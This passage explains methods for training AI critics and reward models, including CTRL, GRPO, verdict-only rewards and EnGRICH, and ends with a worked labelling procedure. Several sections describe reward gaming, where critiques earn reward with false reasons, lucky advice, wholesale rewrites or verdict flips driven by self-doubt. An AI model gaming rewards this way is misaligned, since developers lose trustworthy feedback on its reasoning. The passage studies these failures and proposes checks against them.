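In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) train a critic called CTRL to review computer programs. During training they can run each program against unit tests, which are small checks with a known correct output, but the finished critic has to work without them.

In the first stage, the researchers turn the test results into a hint for the writer. If the program passes every test, the hint is that it is correct. If it fails them all, the hint is that it is entirely wrong and needs a fresh start. If it passes only some, the hint includes a failing input with the expected and actual outputs, and the error message if the program crashes. The researchers instruct the writer not to mention the hint and drop any critique that does. They then remove the hints and fine-tune the 32-billion-parameter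 Qwen2.5-Coder on the critiques.

An untrained copy of Qwen2.5-Coder reads each critique and revises the program, which measures how useful the critique is. The table shows results on CodeContests, a set of hard programming problems, as percentages of all programs.

| Feedback given to the reviser | Correct after one revision | Wrong programs fixed | Right programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| No revision | 7.88 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
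| Raw test results | 8.97 | 2.42 | 1.33 |
| Untrained critic that sees the test results | 11.76 | 3.88 | 0.00 |
| Untrained critic, blind | 8.36 | 2.30 | 1.82 |
| Critic trained on hinted critiques, blind | 8.36 | 3.52 | 3.03 |
| The same critic after reinforcement learning, blind | 11.76 | 4.73 | 0.85 |

Critiques written with access to the test results were very useful. But without the results, a critic trained to imitate such critiques was no more useful than an untrained one. It led the reviser to fix more wrong programs, but also to break nearly two in five of the programs that were already right.

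The F1 score of its verdicts, averaged over passing and failing programs, did improve, from 61.2% to 68.6%. Training on hinted critiques therefore taught the model to tell good programs from bad ones more accurately, without making its advice more useful overall. We would expect this pattern if the labels carry over to blind judging more easily than the explanations do. The experiment doesn't fully establish that they do, because the researchers didn't train a second critic on blind critiques, and hints for programs that failed every test contained no information about the cause.

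The hint also helps only when the critique writer is capable. The researchers gave the test results to critics of three sizes before any training. The seven-billion-parameter critics never improved on the original programs, and when they advised a generator of their own size, it lost a third of its successes. The counts are small, but the result resembles the earlier finding that a reference doesn't help a judge that can't use it.

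### Rewarding a critique for the repair it produces

In the second stage, CTRL's critic writes blind. For each program it writes eight critiques, and the generator produces one revision from each. A critique earns a reward of 1 if the revised program passes all its tests, and 0 otherwise. Training then raises or lowers the probability of each critique according to how it did compared with the other seven:

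$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

*R<sub>i</sub>* is the reward for critique *i*, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight rewards. This method is called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), and most of the reinforcement learning in this section uses a version of it.

After training, the critic was as useful without seeing the test results as the untrained critic had been with them (last row of the table). After three rounds of critique and revision, 15.15% of the programs were correct. The critic's F1 on verdicts rose only from 68.6% to 69.1%, so almost all the improvement was in its advice. The critic also helped a stronger generator that it had not trained with, raising GPT-4o's score from 20.61% to 23.03%.

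The model writes these critiques without a hint, although they may still show the effects of hints from the first stage. A critique must also do more than reach the right verdict to earn the reward, but one that gives a false reason can still earn it if the advice that follows happens to work.

One critique that Xie and colleagues publish illustrates this. The task is to count the stretches of a string of 0s and 1s that contain at most *k* zeros or at most *k* ones. The program counts each group separately and adds the totals, so it double-counts stretches that belong to both. The critique mentions this overlap but also falsely claims that the program doesn't consider every possible stretch. It then recommends checking every stretch one by one, which would give the right count, though slowly. A reviser could follow this advice without understanding the original error.

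CTRL's critiques may often advise starting again. Programs revised with CTRL resembled the originals less than those revised with an untrained critic (average similarity 0.31 versus 0.48). On another set of problems, 16.6% of the programs revised with CTRL ran out of time, compared with 10.5% of the originals. Rewriting from scratch is a reasonable way to repair a program, but a successful rewrite is weaker evidence that the critique found the real fault.

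### Rewarding only the verdict

Most generative reward models learn largely from a simpler signal, whether their final preference is correct. Li and colleagues list DeepSeek-GRM and RM-R1 among the models trained this way.

In this kind of training, the model writes critiques without seeing the correct answer, so no new answer-conditioned text enters the data, and the model can reproduce every rewarded critique without it. But if the model has already learned from answer-conditioned critiques, it starts with habits picked up from them, such as writing "Expected Answer". Reinforcement learning removes such a phrase only if the phrase makes verdicts less accurate.

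Training doesn't remove bad reasons, because the reward doesn't depend on them. Suppose a model writes eight critiques of the response about Carol. Three complain about mixed units, two complain about double counting, and three approve the response. The five complaints each earn a reward of 1 and the approvals earn 0, so the average is 5/8 and each complaint is 0.375 above it. Training therefore reinforces all five equally, even though only one of the two kinds of complaint is true.

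Across many problems, a reward for correct verdicts somewhat discourages inventing faults, since a model that does so indiscriminately will reject correct responses. But the model can still earn the reward by working out the answer itself, basing its verdict on that answer, and then adding any complaint that fits. The reward is the same whether or not the complaint is true. Wang, Liu and colleagues saw this effect when training on verdicts alone made their model's reasons match the experts' less often.

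Li and colleagues add a reward for the reasons. They train a helper model on human critiques to write a list of points that a sound critique of a given pair of responses should cover. A second helper marks each point as covered, missing or misstated. With *m*, *u* and *e* standing for the numbers of points in these three groups, the score is:

$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

A critique that covers two of four points, omits one and misstates one scores 4/7, or about 0.57. A misstated point counts twice as heavily against the score as a missing one, which discourages the model from padding its critique with guesses. The reward is 0 for a wrong verdict, however good the reasons, and 1 plus a multiple of *q* for a right one.

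Across seven benchmarks, a 12-billion-parameter model averaged 67.4% after training on verdicts alone and 70.3% after training with the full method, EnGRICH. When the model was trained without the score for reasons, 25.8% of its correct verdicts came with an unreliable critique, compared with 17.1% when the score was included. GPT-5.5 judged reliability by comparing the critiques with human ones.

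The difference also affected models trained with these reward models. A small assistant scored 84.8% on IFEval, a test of instruction following, before this training. It scored 83.7% after training with the verdict-only reward model and 87.1% after training with EnGRICH's.

### Help only after every blind attempt has failed

Reinforcement learning on verdicts has trouble with hard questions. If every critique in a group reaches the wrong verdict, all the rewards are equal, so no critique is above or below average and the model learns nothing from the group. STaR dealt with a similar problem by showing the model the correct answer and having it try again.

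EnGRICH reveals less. The researchers pick one failed attempt at random, and the model revises it while seeing the list of points and the marks but not the known preference. The helper that wrote the list saw only the question and the two responses, so the list doesn't contain the preferred response or a reference. A revision with the right verdict replaces the failed attempt, and the model trains on it as if it had written the critique from the question and responses alone.

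Without these retries, the 12-billion-parameter model's average fell by about one point. More than half of the drop came from one benchmark, RewardBench 2, where accuracy fell from 59.9% to 55.7%. The share of correct verdicts with unreliable critiques rose from 17.1% to 19.9%.

The weakness is that only two verdicts are possible and every earlier attempt chose the wrong one, so any feedback that makes the model doubt itself pushes it towards the right verdict. A revision that changes the verdict without answering the criticism loses some of the extra reward given for good reasons, but it still earns the full reward for the verdict. Developers could check for this by giving the same kind of feedback on correct attempts. If the model abandons those just as often, the feedback is only making it doubt itself.

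### A worked procedure for the song-writing problem

Developers can combine parts of these methods so that the labelling model sees the reference only when it needs to. The example below starts with the response that gives 12% for Carol's editing time. The studies above provide some support for the individual steps, but none tested the whole sequence.

**Blind draft.** The labelling model first solves the problem in a separate call, then writes eight critiques of the response without seeing the reference. The verdict filter removes any that approve the response. Suppose two critiques remain, both claiming that the response counts the recording time twice. The filter can't detect that this claim is wrong, so both critiques go to the recheck described below before the developers decide whether a hint is necessary. The recheck rejects both. If either had been sound, the developers would have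 kept it and not used a hint.

**Conditioned retry.** The labelling model now sees the response, followed by the reference. It must quote the passage it objects to and explain what is wrong with it, in a few sentences and without mentioning the reference. The developers begin with the final answer, 20%, and add the worked solution only if that isn't enough, because a worked solution can make the writer object to a harmless difference in method. The retry produces this critique:

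> "90 / 7.5" divides minutes by hours, which mixes units. Editing should come to 20% of the total. Verdict: incorrect.

In a **blind recheck**, the developers run the claim check from the previous section with the still untrained reward model as the checker. They add a false claim, such as "The response leaves out the editing time", to the real ones. The checker confirms the mixed units and rejects the false claim, but it can't confirm the 20% without solving the problem itself.

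The developers can add a repair test, in which a model revises the response once with the critique in view and once without it. The critique passes if it makes a correct revision more likely. Carol's problem is so easy that a good solver may succeed every time without help. The test would then be uninformative, and the developers would have to rely on the check of the claims. A critique could also pass only because the reviser copied the 20% from it.

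**Removal of leaked text.** The second sentence of the critique states a result without showing where it comes from, so the developers delete it:

> "90 / 7.5" divides minutes by hours, which mixes units. Verdict: incorrect.

The developers then repeat the recheck and the repair test on the shortened version, because a deletion can remove the only support for a verdict. This critique still explains what is wrong. If the retry had produced only the sentence about 20%, nothing useful would remain and they would discard the critique. Deleting is safer than asking the labelling model to rewrite the critique, since a rewrite with the reference in view could leak it again.

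Responses labelled correct follow the same path, except that if all eight blind drafts reject one, the developers should check the answer key and the response's reasoning before they ask for a retry. Otherwise the labelling model may defend a wrong key, or approve bad reasoning that happened to reach the right answer.

With this procedure, only a small part of the data is conditioned, meaning written by a model that has seen the reference answer. Suppose that blind drafts yield a sound critique for 800 of 1,000 wrong responses. The other 200 go to the conditioned retry, which finds the real fault in 60% of them, roughly GPT-5.2's rate in the test with quotations. Of those 120 critiques, the recheck might confirm 90. The finished set would then have 890 critiques, about a tenth of them conditioned, and 110 responses would have no critique. If the developers record where each critique came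 from, they can train the reward model with and without the 90 conditioned critiques and measure whether including them helps on hard problems.
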